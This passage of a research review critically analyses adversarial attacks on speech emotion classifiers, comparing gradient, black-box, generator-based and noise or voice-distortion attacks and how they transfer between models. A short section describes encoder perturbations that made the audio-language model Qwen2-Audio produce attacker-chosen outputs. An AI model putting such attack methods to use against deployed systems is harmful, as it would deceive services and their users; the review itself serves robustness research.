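On German, JSMA made large changes to a small share of the cells. Its mean change of 0.003 is an average over 33,408 cells, so the total change is about 100. Each step changed one cell by 1, which is a full standard deviation, so JSMA made about 100 such changes, to at most about 0.3% of the grid.

BIM's changes totaled about 5,300, spread thinly over most of the spectrogram. Its perturbation had a Euclidean length between 29 and 36, compared with about 10 for JSMA if JSMA changed each cell only once. JSMA's perturbation was therefore smaller by both measures, but its largest single change was at least four times as big as BIM's.

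The comparison also did not test how small BIM's changes could be. The classifier's accuracy under BIM had already stopped falling at ε = 0.25, the smallest budget the researchers tried. Carlini-Wagner brought accuracy to almost the same level with a mean change between a fifth and a third as large. Running BIM at ε = 0.01 or 0.05 might have shown that it also needed much less than 0.25.

FGSM's mean change was also smaller than its budget, between 0.198 and 0.218 at ε = 0.25, partly because some of the input cannot affect the classifier's prediction. The sizes of the classifier's layers imply that its pooling steps discard the last three of the 29 time steps in each slice and the last two frequency bands, leaving about 88% of the cells. The gradient for the discarded cells is always zero, so FGSM doesn't change them.

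PixelAttack had by far the tightest limit. It could change at most ten cells, compared with up to about 100 for JSMA, and its total change on German was about 19. Its last place is therefore weak evidence about black-box attacks in general. Raising the limit from five cells to ten lowered accuracy on Italian from 43.3% to 36.4%, and the researchers recommended trying more cells.

Changing just one of the spectrogram's 33,408 cells reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 66.9% on German, from 87.2% to 64.3% on Italian and from 91.1% to 51.7% on English. An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can therefore reduce its accuracy considerably, provided they can edit the spectrogram directly.

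### Boundary Attack on English speech

Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to only 20.4% on English, compared with 4.5% on German and 7.6% on Italian. Facchinetti and colleagues suggest that the attack may be more sensitive to its settings, or unsuited to spectrograms of English speech. Its limited number of iterations doesn't obviously explain the difference, because stopping this attack early should leave a large perturbation, not a correct prediction.

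The attack may instead have failed to find a starting point. The researchers allowed it up to 100 attempts for each clip. If the attempts were random noise, and the English classifier labelled almost all noise as "fear", for instance, the attack would have had nowhere to start for clips the classifier already labelled as fear. Each emotion accounts for a fifth of the English recordings, or about 358 test clips, which is close to the roughly 365 clips that were correct after the attack, although the match may be a coincidence. Starting from real clips with other emotions would avoid the problem.

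### Copies of the same recording, and altered sound

The German test set has 837 clips from no more than 339 recordings, so many must be versions of the same recording. The researchers split the data at random and don't mention keeping versions of a recording together. If each clip had a 64% chance of going into the training set, the chance that all eight other versions of a test clip were left out of it is about 0.03%. Nearly every test clip would then have had a slower, faster, higher-pitched or lower-pitched copy in the training data.

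This makes the original accuracy of around 90% higher than it would be on new recordings. The same actors also appear in both sets, and removing anger and the emotions that overlapped most made the task easier. All seven attacks faced the same classifier and clips, so the overlap between the sets doesn't clearly favour any of them. But the clips are not independent, so differences of one or two percentage points are even less reliable than they would be with the same number of independent clips. The researchers also attacked only one trained classifier per language, so another training run might have changed the ranking of the attacks.

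The accuracies were measured on edited spectrograms, and Facchinetti and colleagues report no test of whether the attacks still worked after conversion back to sound. They converted some examples to audio and say a listener can usually detect the attack because the sound is noticeably quieter, but they didn't run a formal listening test. The examples they show are from JSMA and have an almost uniform loss of amplitude, with a few isolated points that stand out.

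Oddly, changing about 100 cells made a whole recording quieter. The software may have rescaled each example to its loudest cell, so that a few very strong cells made everything else fainter. In that case, converting the spectrogram caused the drop in volume, but a real attacker would have to convert it too. A mean change of 0.003 therefore doesn't show that JSMA is hard to hear.

### The success rates that the results allow

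The published figures still give a range for each attack's success rate on clips that the classifier originally labelled correctly. The German classifier labelled 761 clips correctly before the attack and 56 after BIM. BIM's success rate on those 761 clips was therefore between 93%, if all 56 were also labelled correctly before the attack, and 100%, if all 56 were originally mislabelled.

| Attack | German | Italian | English |
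|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99–100% | 97–100% | 98–100% |
| DeepFool | 93–100% | 90–100% | 94–100% |
| BIM | 93–100% | 91–100% | 94–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92–100% | 90–100% | 93–100% |
| FGSM | 88–98% | 92–100% | 84–94% |
| Boundary Attack | 95–100% | 91–100% | 78–87% |
| PixelAttack | 40–50% | 58–73% | 65–74% |

These ranges depend on the published accuracies but not on any assumption about the software. JSMA, DeepFool, BIM and Carlini-Wagner each fooled the classifier on at least 90% of these clips in every language. Their ranges all reach 100%, so the results don't establish an order among them. JSMA may be slightly stronger, or all four may be equally successful.

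Boundary Attack may have matched the four strongest white-box attacks on German and Italian, but it was certainly less successful on English. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore sometimes do as much damage as one with the gradients, if large changes are acceptable. Boundary Attack's mean change was 5 to 9 times as large as BIM's. The four white-box attacks were also more consistent across the three datasets, although a better starting point might have removed Boundary Attack's weakness on English.

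The study compares only FGSM and BIM at an equal budget. At ε = 0.25, FGSM left about 143 German clips correctly classified. The classifier had misclassified only 76 clips before the attack, so at least 67 of the 143 were correct from the start. BIM left 56 correct, which makes it the stronger attack on German speech even if all 56 were correct from the start. It also made smaller changes on average. On English, accuracy was 5.9% under BIM and 14.6% under FGSM, while on Italian the two were within three clips of each other.

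## Attacks on raw speech and pretrained models, and whether they transfer

An attack on the waveform produces a playable recording, so an attacker can compute it on one classifier (the surrogate) and send the same file to another (the victim). These attacks succeed on nearly every clip against the classifier they were computed on, even if it is a large pretrained model. The success rate usually drops on a different classifier, sometimes to a third, and the attack that did best on the surrogate may not do best on the victim.

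### The first attack on the waveform

Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, trained two classifiers, WaveRNN and WaveCNN, to distinguish angry from sad speech in IEMOCAP. Both cut a six-second clip into 40-millisecond frames and pass each frame through the same kind of convolutional layers. WaveRNN then processes the frames in order with an LSTM layer, while WaveCNN uses more convolutional layers.

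Gong and Poellabauer wanted to fool WaveRNN but computed the perturbations on WaveCNN, because WaveRNN's gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 of the 96,000 samples. In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early frame is a product with one factor for each later frame. If every factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about 0.003% of its size over a hundred frames. Gong and Poellabauer argue that the gradient must vanish in long recordings, but their proof leaves out the layer's weights, which can make the factors larger than 1. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient causes trouble only if it rounds to zero or its sign is unreliable. Later gradient attacks, including those of Facchinetti and colleagues, did work through LSTM layers.

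They applied FGSM twice, with a budget of 0.015 on waveforms scaled to run from 0 to 1. WaveCNN's error rate rose from 15% to 42.5%, and WaveRNN's from 16% to 48%. The attack raised the error rate of the victim, WaveRNN, more than that of the surrogate, WaveCNN. The same happened when they trained the two networks to recognise the speaker's gender or identity. On identity, WaveRNN's error rate doubled from 31% to 62%, while WaveCNN's rose from 29% to 44%.

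This result is odd because a gradient attack should work best on the model whose gradient it uses. WaveRNN may be more fragile. Small perturbations hardly affected it, but its error rate rose steeply once they exceeded a certain size. Gong and Poellabauer suggest that the perturbations transfer because the two networks have the same front-end layers, which probably learn similar filters.

Gong and Poellabauer also wrongly treat 50% as the highest possible error rate with two emotions. Random guessing gives 50%, and a strong attack can exceed it. Both classifiers stayed near 50% at a budget of 0.02, and they report that all their classifiers were guessing at 0.08. The perturbations may have masked the emotion, or pushed every clip towards the same label, without reliably turning "angry" into "sad" and vice versa. Random noise of equal size would have been a useful comparison, but they tried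 it only on human listeners.

Their case for attacking the waveform directly is more convincing. They reproduced an earlier attack that edits Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and then rebuilds the audio. The rebuilding step alone distorted the recording as much as their own perturbation would at a budget of 0.101. That is nearly seven times the budget that raised WaveRNN's error rate to 48%.

### Training a generator on one victim after another

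A perturbation that fools several models should be more likely to fool a new one. Ren, Han and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Enhancing Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*, using DEMoS and three image-style classifiers, CNN-4, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They attacked the log-Mel spectrogram rather than the waveform.

Their attacker is a generator with four convolutional layers. It takes a spectrogram and outputs a perturbation of the same size, with values from 0 to 1, so it can only increase the spectrogram's values. Its loss combines the Carlini-Wagner penalty with the mean squared difference between the original and altered spectrograms.

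Training on all three classifiers at once takes a lot of memory. Training on them in turn takes less, but the generator tends to forget how to fool the earlier ones. Ren and colleagues therefore added a penalty called elastic weight consolidation:

total loss = loss on the new classifier + λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is one of the generator's weights, θᵢ* is its value after training against the previous classifier, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight mattered for fooling that classifier. Suppose two weights each change by 0.5. If F is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other, they add 2.5 and 0.025 to the sum, so training mostly changes the weights that matter less. Ren and colleagues call the method lifelong learning.

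The table gives the unweighted average recall on the test set after each attack. Guessing among the seven emotions would give about 14%. "New" marks a classifier that the generator was not trained on.

| How the generator was trained | CNN-4 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On CNN-4 only | 21.9% | 46.1% (new) | 54.5% (new) |
| On ResNet-50 only | 56.0% (new) | 42.1% (new) | 20.7% |
| On CNN-4, then VGG-16, with the penalty | 30.1% | 29.7% | 46.9% (new) |
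| On ResNet-50, then VGG-16, with the penalty | 54.1% (new) | 21.7% | 36.3% |
| On all three, shallowest first, with the penalty | 38.5% | 26.4% | 33.4% |
| On all three, shallowest first, without it | 41.4% | 28.8% | 18.9% |
| On all three at once | 28.0% | 18.5% | 23.9% |

Training the attack on a second classifier made it only slightly more effective against a third, lowering recall from 54.5% to 46.9% for ResNet-50 and from 56.0% to 54.1% for CNN-4. Training on all three together gave the most even results, but these don't measure transfer to an unseen classifier.

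The benefit of the penalty is also less clear than Ren and colleagues suggest. After the attack was trained on all three classifiers in turn, average recall on the development set, which they used to choose λ, was 29.6% with the penalty and 34.0% without it. On the test set, it was 32.8% with the penalty and 29.7% without it. The penalty did make the attack's effect more even across the three classifiers. They also concluded that shallow classifiers produce more transferable attacks, but the difference between CNN-4 and ResNet-50 as surrogates was large only on the development set.

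They describe the attack as black-box because the generator has no access to the classifiers' parameters. But they trained the generator on a loss that contains the classifier's output, which normally requires the classifier's gradients, and they mention no way of estimating those gradients from queries. The term "black-box" therefore fits only the results marked "new".

### How STAA-Net chooses where to change the sound

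STAA-Net, by Chang and colleagues, also trains a generator, but this one perturbs waveforms and is designed to leave most of each waveform's samples unchanged. It has two outputs for each sample, one for the size of the change and one for whether to make it, because a network that outputs the perturbation directly cannot easily learn to produce exact zeros.

The generator is a small Wave-U-Net, a network that other researchers designed to separate the instruments in a music recording. It compresses the clip and then expands it again in two separate branches. One branch outputs the sizes v and clips them to the budget. The other outputs a score p for each sample, and the generator converts the scores to a mask m, with 1 for scores below 0.5 and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the two gives the perturbation:

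δᵢ = vᵢ · mᵢ.

For example, with a budget of 0.05, the sizes for four samples might be (0.03, −0.05, 0.02, 0.05) and the scores (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The mask is then (0, 1, 0, 1) and the perturbation is (0, −0.05, 0, 0.05).

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The adversarial loss is the correct emotion's score minus the highest score among the other emotions. It stops falling once the wrong emotion leads by a set margin.
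- The magnitude loss is the Euclidean length of v, which discourages large changes.
- The sparsity loss is the sum of the mask, which is the number of samples that change.
- The quantisation loss is the distance between the scores p and the mask m.

A small change to a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so converting scores to a mask blocks the gradient the network needs to learn. During training, STAA-Net therefore applies the conversion at random, only about half the time. It always applies the conversion when attacking, so the generator may perform differently than it did in training. Chang and colleagues added the quantisation loss to reduce this difference.

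When Chang and colleagues removed the second branch or the sparsity loss, the generator changed every sample. Removing the magnitude loss made training unstable. They report that without this loss, and with Emo18 as the surrogate, the generator produced a perturbation of zero on the DEMoS test set. But they also list a success rate of 12.86% on Emo18 for that generator, and a perturbation of zero shouldn't change any labels. Either some perturbations weren't zero or the test procedure itself changed some predictions.

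### Which clips count as successes

The success rates in this experiment are the share of all clips for which the attack changed the predicted emotion, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Chang and colleagues' wording is ambiguous, but their figures fit only this definition.

The IEMOCAP test set has 1,151 clips, and all 24 success rates above zero correspond to a whole number of clips out of 1,151. Each rate had only about a one in nine chance of doing so by luck, so the rates must be calculated over all the clips. Emo18 labelled 590 clips correctly before the attack, and PGD was counted as succeeding on 924, so at least 334 of the successes were on clips that Emo18 had already got wrong. Emo18's predictions on those clips must have changed, because unchanged errors don't count as successes, as shown earlier by the single-sample attack's score of zero.

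Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. This makes a large difference for all four models on IEMOCAP, but little for the two pretrained models on DEMoS, which classified over 90% of clips correctly.

### Results on DEMoS

Chang and colleagues compared STAA-Net with three other attacks, all adapted to change few samples. They limited PGD to a fixed number of positions, chosen to make it about as sparse as STAA-Net. SparseFool's algorithm determined how many samples it changed, while the one-pixel attack could change only one. These three attacks ran for at most 20 steps each, and no attack could change a sample by more than 0.05.

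Emo18 and Zhao19 are the small networks, and wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are the pretrained ones. The table shows the share of test clips whose prediction changed.

| Surrogate | Attack | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM | Samples changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo18 | PGD | 67.78% | 52.65% | 27.66% | 12.60% | 9.94% |
| Emo18 | SparseFool | 13.38% | 12.65% | 12.56% | 9.46% | 98.00% |
| Emo18 | One-pixel | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.04% | One sample |
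| Emo18 | STAA-Net | 78.50% | 53.63% | 41.29% | 28.39% | 6.25% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 74.19% | 65.12% | 99.05% | 33.55% | 23.13% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | SparseFool | 39.31% | 43.23% | 48.47% | 37.03% | 99.73% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | One-pixel | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.04% | One sample |
| wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 78.07% | 82.41% | 76.09% | 52.09% | 12.93% |

PGD almost always succeeded against wav2vec 2.0 when it could use that model's gradients, but it changed only a third of WavLM's predictions. STAA-Net was less effective than PGD on wav2vec 2.0 but more effective on WavLM, however one counts successes. It made WavLM mislabel between 48% and 56% of the clips that WavLM had originally labelled correctly, compared with between 28% and 36% for PGD.

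This fits Chang and colleagues' explanation that PGD adapts its perturbation too closely to one model and one clip, while a generator has to learn patterns that work across many clips. But the limit on how many samples PGD could change may also have reduced its transfer. SparseFool changed nearly every sample and transferred to WavLM slightly better than PGD, although it was only half as successful on the surrogate. When Chang and colleagues removed STAA-Net's own sparsity loss, its success rate on WavLM rose from 52.09% to 72.90%. PGD without the limit might therefore have transferred better too, but they didn't test this.

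Changing more of the waveform's samples didn't always make the attack more successful. With Emo18 as the surrogate, removing the sparsity loss cut STAA-Net's success rate on WavLM from 28.39% to 7.83%. Changing more samples seems to help only when the surrogate is similar enough to the victim that useful changes can be identified from it.

The budget prevents SparseFool from staying sparse. If no sample can change by more than 0.05, changing a few samples can't move the clip across the decision boundary, so the attack keeps changing more. If every sample reached its limit, the result would resemble a single FGSM step, which may explain why SparseFool did so much worse than PGD on both surrogates.

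The results for the small networks also look suspicious because perturbations that PGD computed on wav2vec 2.0 changed 74.19% of Emo18's predictions, while those computed with Emo18's own gradients changed 67.78%. The wav2vec 2.0 perturbations also altered more than twice as many samples, so the amount of noise may be the main reason Emo18's predictions changed. Chang and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size.

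STAA-Net's rates on the small networks could also mean that it pushes nearly every clip towards one emotion. If a network predicted seven emotions about equally often before the attack, this would change about six-sevenths of its predictions, or 86%. The rates on Emo18 and Zhao19 reached 78% to 82% with wav2vec 2.0 as the surrogate. Recall for each emotion after the attack would show whether this happened, but Chang and colleagues report recall only before the attack.

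### Results on IEMOCAP

On IEMOCAP, where the budget was 0.01, the attacks were harder to separate. The one-pixel attack changed no test predictions at all.

| Surrogate | Attack | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM | Samples changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo18 | PGD | 80.28% | 61.25% | 41.09% | 40.40% | 29.19% |
| Emo18 | SparseFool | 25.02% | 19.64% | 10.95% | 15.38% | 97.29% |
| Emo18 | STAA-Net | 71.16% | 79.24% | 46.39% | 51.17% | 24.97% |
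| wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 54.39% | 47.52% | 91.83% | 35.71% | 15.89% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | SparseFool | 26.59% | 23.46% | 30.67% | 24.41% | 96.32% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 61.86% | 54.56% | 65.33% | 45.61% | 4.61% |

PGD now beat STAA-Net on both surrogate models, but STAA-Net still changed more predictions in 22 of 24 transfers to other models, counting both datasets and both sets of clips. The two exceptions were on the validation clips, where PGD transferred better from Emo18 to wav2vec 2.0 (37.25% against 29.97%) and WavLM (41.64% against 36.76%).

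STAA-Net's lead over PGD is less certain here than on DEMoS because the models make so many mistakes. With wav2vec 2.0 as the surrogate, STAA-Net could have fooled WavLM on 19% to 68% of the clips it originally got right, and PGD on 4% to 53%. These ranges overlap, so PGD could have fooled WavLM on more of those clips than STAA-Net did.

The best surrogate also changed with the dataset. On DEMoS, perturbations from wav2vec 2.0 transferred to WavLM far better than those from Emo18. On the IEMOCAP test clips, Emo18 was a slightly better surrogate for WavLM, even though Emo18 itself labelled barely half of the clips correctly. STAA-Net's perturbations learned from Emo18 changed five times as many samples as those learned from wav2vec 2.0, so the amount of change may again matter more than the choice of surrogate.

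All these transfers took place under conditions that favoured the attacker. Chang and colleagues trained the surrogate and victim models on the same recordings with the same labels, and cut the clips to the same length. An outsider attacking a commercial service wouldn't know its training data, its list of emotions or how it prepares recordings.

### Time per clip

STAA-Net took 0.01 seconds per clip on both datasets. On the IEMOCAP test set, PGD took 2.26 seconds per clip with Emo18 as the surrogate and 0.74 with wav2vec 2.0. The one-pixel attack took about a minute per clip with either surrogate. SparseFool was the slowest, at 418 seconds per clip with Emo18, or more than five days for the whole test set.

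STAA-Net is fast, but it isn't suited to the live attack on ongoing speech that Chang and colleagues have in mind. Its generator needs the complete clip as input (6 seconds on DEMoS and 8.7 seconds on IEMOCAP), so it can't start until the speaker has finished. A live attack would have to work on much shorter pieces or add a perturbation prepared in advance, and Chang and colleagues tested neither.

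### Why changing one audio sample fails

The one-pixel attack almost completely failed, which seems to contradict Facchinetti and colleagues' results, where PixelAttack did considerable damage by changing ten cells of a spectrogram. But the two experiments differ in how many values the attacker could change, how much each could change, and how large a space the attack had to search.

The number of values changed explains only part of the difference, because PixelAttack also did damage by changing a single cell. The limit on how much each value can change probably matters more. On German speech, PixelAttack changed each of its ten cells by about two standard deviations, while the limit for each audio sample was 0.05 on DEMoS and 0.01 on IEMOCAP.

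A spectrogram cell also summarises far more sound than one sample does. If speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, a 23-millisecond window of 368 samples has a total energy of 368 × 0.05² = 0.92. A click of 0.05 on one sample has an energy of 0.0025, about 0.3% of the window's total, spread over all frequencies. Raising one cell by two standard deviations would require coordinated changes to hundreds of samples.

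Under this limit, PGD had to change about 9,500 of the 96,000 samples in each DEMoS clip to alter two-thirds of Emo18's predictions. A single sample could have the same effect only if the network were thousands of times more sensitive to it than to a typical one.

The search was also too short to try most positions. Chang and colleagues allowed 20 steps, so even with 400 candidates per step, as in the original image attack, it could try at most about 8,000 of the 96,000 positions. A longer search might find a few more successful attacks, but the other two differences suggest it wouldn't find many.

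### Attacking the pretrained encoder alone

Many emotion classifiers share the same pretrained encoder and differ only in the small network on top. An attacker who can fool the encoder may not need to know anything about the classifier. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested this on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on a weighted average of its layers, using four emotions from IEMOCAP.

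Their attack ignores emotions altogether. It averages the encoder's layers with equal weights and uses BIM to move the resulting representation z as far as possible from its original position:

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂, with no sample changing by more than ε.

They ran this on 100 clips, all of which the classifiers labelled correctly before the attack. They repeated the experiment three times and compared the results with those from Gaussian noise at a similar level.

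| Perturbation | Accuracy with wav2vec 2.0 | Accuracy with HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| Computed on the other encoder | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Computed on the same encoder | 79.3% | 78.3% |

This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier experiments provide, because noise of similar strength did less damage in both directions. The effect is modest, however. On average, perturbations computed on the other encoder caused errors on 9% of clips with HuBERT and 13% with wav2vec 2.0, with standard deviations over the three repetitions of 2.7 and 6.0 percentage points, respectively. Perturbations that Wu and colleagues computed on HuBERT to attack speech recognition moved wav2vec 2.0's representation by 58% of its length, compared with 81% for perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 itself and 30% for noise.

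Even on the same encoder, the attack missed almost four clips in five. A recent analysis by Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, suggests why. With a linear classifier on top, the prediction can't change as long as

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ < m(x),

where m(x) is the distance from the original representation to the nearest decision boundary. Moving further than m(x) makes a change possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the representation may move alongside the boundary instead of across it. An attacker who knows the classifier can aim at the boundary. Mousavi and colleagues compared the two approaches on a version of wav2vec 2.0 that they had trained to resist attacks. Maximising the movement left 44.3% of emotion clips correctly labelled, while aiming at the boundary left 32.1%.

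They also measured how well ordinary pretrained models withstand white-box attacks, using the large versions of three encoders, again with a linear classifier and four emotions from IEMOCAP. Each of the four attacks used 50 steps and two starting points, and a clip counted as correct only if all four failed on it. The perturbation limit was 30 decibels by the energy-based formula, so the perturbation's Euclidean length was at most 3.2% of the clip's.

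| Encoder | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under all four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| HuBERT Large | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| WavLM Large | 71.2% | 1.3% |

The attacks thus succeeded on at least 98% of the clips initially classified correctly. This result is consistent with Chang and colleagues' PGD attack, which almost always succeeded on the smaller wav2vec 2.0. Here the attacker could perturb any position, and the method of counting successes was not in doubt.

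### Whether larger models resist better

An earlier experiment found more encouraging results for large models. *TrustSER* (Feng, Hebbar and Narayanan, 2023) ran FGSM on emotion classifiers with seven frozen encoders, including three sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. It set the SNR at 45 decibels, counted only clips that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, and averaged the success rates over IEMOCAP and three other English datasets.

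| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | FGSM success rate |
|---|---|---|
| APC | 4.1 | 88.2% |
| Whisper Tiny | 8.2 | 78.9% |
| Whisper Base | 20.6 | 73.2% |
| TERA | 21.3 | 70.7% |
| Whisper Small | 88.2 | 61.0% |
| WavLM Base+ | 94.7 | 57.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 95.0 | 53.9% |

The success rate falls with each increase in encoder size, and Feng and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. However, the encoders also differ in design and training data, and FGSM takes only one step. The loss may curve more sharply in a deeper network, so that a single step misses perturbations that an iterative attack would find.

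Mousavi and colleagues' results support this caution, since their attacks left even larger encoders with almost no correct predictions. However, they allowed larger perturbations. If Feng and colleagues used the energy-based formula, the 45-decibel perturbations were less than a fifth as large as those at 30 decibels. Running PGD at 45 decibels on all seven encoders would show whether encoder size itself helps.

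### Why attacks on pretrained models might transfer

Research on speech-to-text gives a possible reason to expect attacks to transfer between pretrained models. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) computed perturbations on some models and used them to make other speech recognisers output text of the attacker's choice. Earlier work had found this kind of transfer very difficult against large models, but it worked on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and similar ones. Olivier and colleagues varied how the models were trained and identified self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, as the main cause.

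The evidence from emotion recognition is mixed. On DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 was a much better surrogate for WavLM than a small network without pretraining, as one would expect, but on the IEMOCAP test clips it was slightly worse. Neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining, because the two surrogates also differ in size, design and accuracy, and the perturbations differ in how many samples they change.

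### Newer attacks on features and audio-language models

Sun, Chang and colleagues (June 2026) proposed in *SIGMA* a different way to choose which values to change. Their attack starts from the features that a self-supervised model extracts from speech. A saliency map estimates how much each value contributed to the prediction, and the attack may change only the most influential values, within a size limit. The attacker computes this selection, or mask, once and can reuse it with other models and other sparse attacks, which saves time.

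Sun and colleagues tested SIGMA on IEMOCAP and TESS, another English dataset of acted speech. They describe its success rates as competitive at equal budgets, and accept some loss of success to keep the model's explanation of its prediction consistent. A change to extracted features, like an edit to a spectrogram, may not correspond to a sound that someone could play. Reusing the mask is also a weaker form of transfer than reusing the finished recording, because the attacker still has to compute the changes inside the mask.

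Audio-language models, which answer questions about a recording in text, give attackers another shared encoder to target. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) found a single perturbation that made Qwen2-Audio produce outputs of their choice across many recordings and speakers. They needed access to the audio encoder but not to the language model behind it. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports success rates of up to 96% for encoder attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, but limited transfer between models with different encoders. It also found that speech recognisers reacted mainly to the size of the distortion and much less to the attacker's objective. Without noise tests, the same could be true of the small emotion classifiers. Neither of these experiments asked a model to identify a speaker's emotion.

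## Tests with everyday noise, altered voices, loudspeakers and listeners

In published experiments, café noise, a distorted voice and a few steady tones have each made emotion classifiers fail on a large share of clips. These attacks are closer to what a real microphone could pick up, but they are often audible, and some also change the emotion people hear.

### Café, meeting and station noise

Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, proposed what they called the first black-box attack on emotion recognition. They mixed noise from a café, a meeting and a station into recorded speech. To set the noise level, they estimated the background noise already in each clip, gave the new noise the same mean and variance, and multiplied it by a factor ε between 0.1 and 2. At ε = 2, the added noise is 6 decibels louder than the clip's own background.

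Latif and colleagues used an LSTM to classify clips as positive or negative in emotion from a standard set of voice measurements. At ε = 2, its error rate rose from 31.65% to 56.87% on FAU-AIBO and from 43.59% to 66.87% on IEMOCAP. Even before the attack, the classifier was only about six points better than guessing on IEMOCAP. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper they report a highest error rate of 68.82% under café noise on FAU-AIBO.

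Five people also compared 200 noisy clips with the originals. They couldn't tell 96% of the IEMOCAP clips and 91% of the FAU-AIBO clips from the originals. This is a strict test, because a clip that sounds identical must also convey the same emotion. But the clips had different values of ε and the results aren't broken down by value, so the listeners may have missed the faint noise and noticed the loud noise that reduced accuracy most.

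### Distorting the voice

In *Black-box adversarial attacks through speech distortion for speech emotion recognition*, Gao, Yan and Dong (2022) borrowed three distortions from research on hiding a speaker's identity. The distortions themselves don't use the classifier, but Gao and colleagues used its accuracy to choose the strength of each one.

- Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) stretches or squeezes the frequency axis, as if the speaker had a shorter or longer throat and mouth. At a setting of 0.15, sound at 1,000 hertz moves to about 1,340 hertz.
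- The McAdams transformation moves the voice's resonances. It writes each resonance as an angle θ between 0 and π and replaces it with θ^α. For audio with 16,000 samples a second, α = 0.8 pulls all the resonances towards about 2,550 hertz, so one at 1,000 hertz rises to about 1,200 and one at 3,500 falls to about 3,280.
- Modulation spectrum smoothing evens out rapid changes in the loudness of each frequency.

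Gao and colleagues tested three classifiers on four emotions from IEMOCAP. CNN-LSTM combines convolutional and LSTM layers, GCN represents the clip as a graph of connected frames, and CNN-MAA processes areas of the spectrogram of several sizes. They measured intelligibility by counting a speech recogniser's word errors, but used no human listeners.

| Distortion | CNN-LSTM accuracy | GCN accuracy | CNN-MAA accuracy | Word error rate |
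|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 11.2% |
| VTLN (0.15) | 11.7% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 21.4% |
| McAdams (0.80) | 9.8% | 10.5% | 8.7% | 17.5% |
| Smoothing (0.25) | 15.0% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 20.1% |

These accuracies are surprisingly low. Guessing among four emotions would give an average recall of 25%. To score 9%, a classifier has to be systematically wrong, for example by calling angry clips sad and sad clips angry. A gradient attack is designed to cause such errors. A fixed distortion could cause them by accident, but it is unlikely that all three distortions did so on all three classifiers. The error rate of 66.87% that Latif and colleagues report for two classes is doubtful for the same reason, since guessing would give 50%.

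The results at the mildest settings are also puzzling. A McAdams coefficient of 0.95 moves a resonance at 1,000 hertz by only about 5%, less than the typical difference between men's and women's voices, yet accuracy fell to about 20%. CNN-MAA's published design even includes training on voices with altered vocal tract lengths. A scoring error is one possible explanation, because Gao and colleagues give accuracy formulas that apply to only two classes.

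In voice anonymisation, the McAdams transformation is supposed to leave emotion intact. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 competition to hide speakers' identities while preserving their words and emotions. One of the organisers' baseline systems used this transformation with random coefficients. To measure how well each system preserved emotion, the organisers used a classifier trained on unaltered IEMOCAP speech. They would therefore interpret a fall in the classifier's recall as lost emotion, while Gao and colleagues interpret it as a fooled classifier, and neither group asked listeners which interpretation was right.

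### When listeners also hear a different emotion

Emotion labels depend much more than transcripts on how a recording sounds. If noise makes a speech recogniser transcribe "stop" as "start", the transcript is wrong because the speaker still said "stop". But if an attacker raises the pitch of a calm voice until people hear agitation, a classifier that labels the voice agitated matches their judgement and hasn't made an error.

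Suppose an attack changes a classifier's prediction on 60 of 100 clips that it originally labelled correctly. If listeners also hear the new emotion in 20 of those 60, the attack fooled the classifier on only 40. Conversely, if listeners hear a new emotion but the prediction stays the same, the classifier is now wrong, although it would count as robust by the usual measures.

In *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021) tested which changes to a recording alter the emotion people hear. They made ten altered versions of each of 900 IEMOCAP clips. Three raters compared each version with its original and judged whether the arousal and valence were the same.

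Rain, wind, coughing, door creaks and clock ticks rarely changed the perceived emotion, even when they were loud. Reverberation and gradual changes in volume also rarely changed it. Lowering the pitch changed the perceived arousal of 29% of clips, and raising it changed 22%. Changing the speed of the whole clip changed perceived arousal in 13% or 28% of clips, depending on the direction. Adding the sound of crying changed perceived arousal in 20% of clips and valence in 22%. Even the most disruptive changes left the perceived emotion unchanged in most clips, so an experimenter has to check each clip instead of ruling out a whole type of change.

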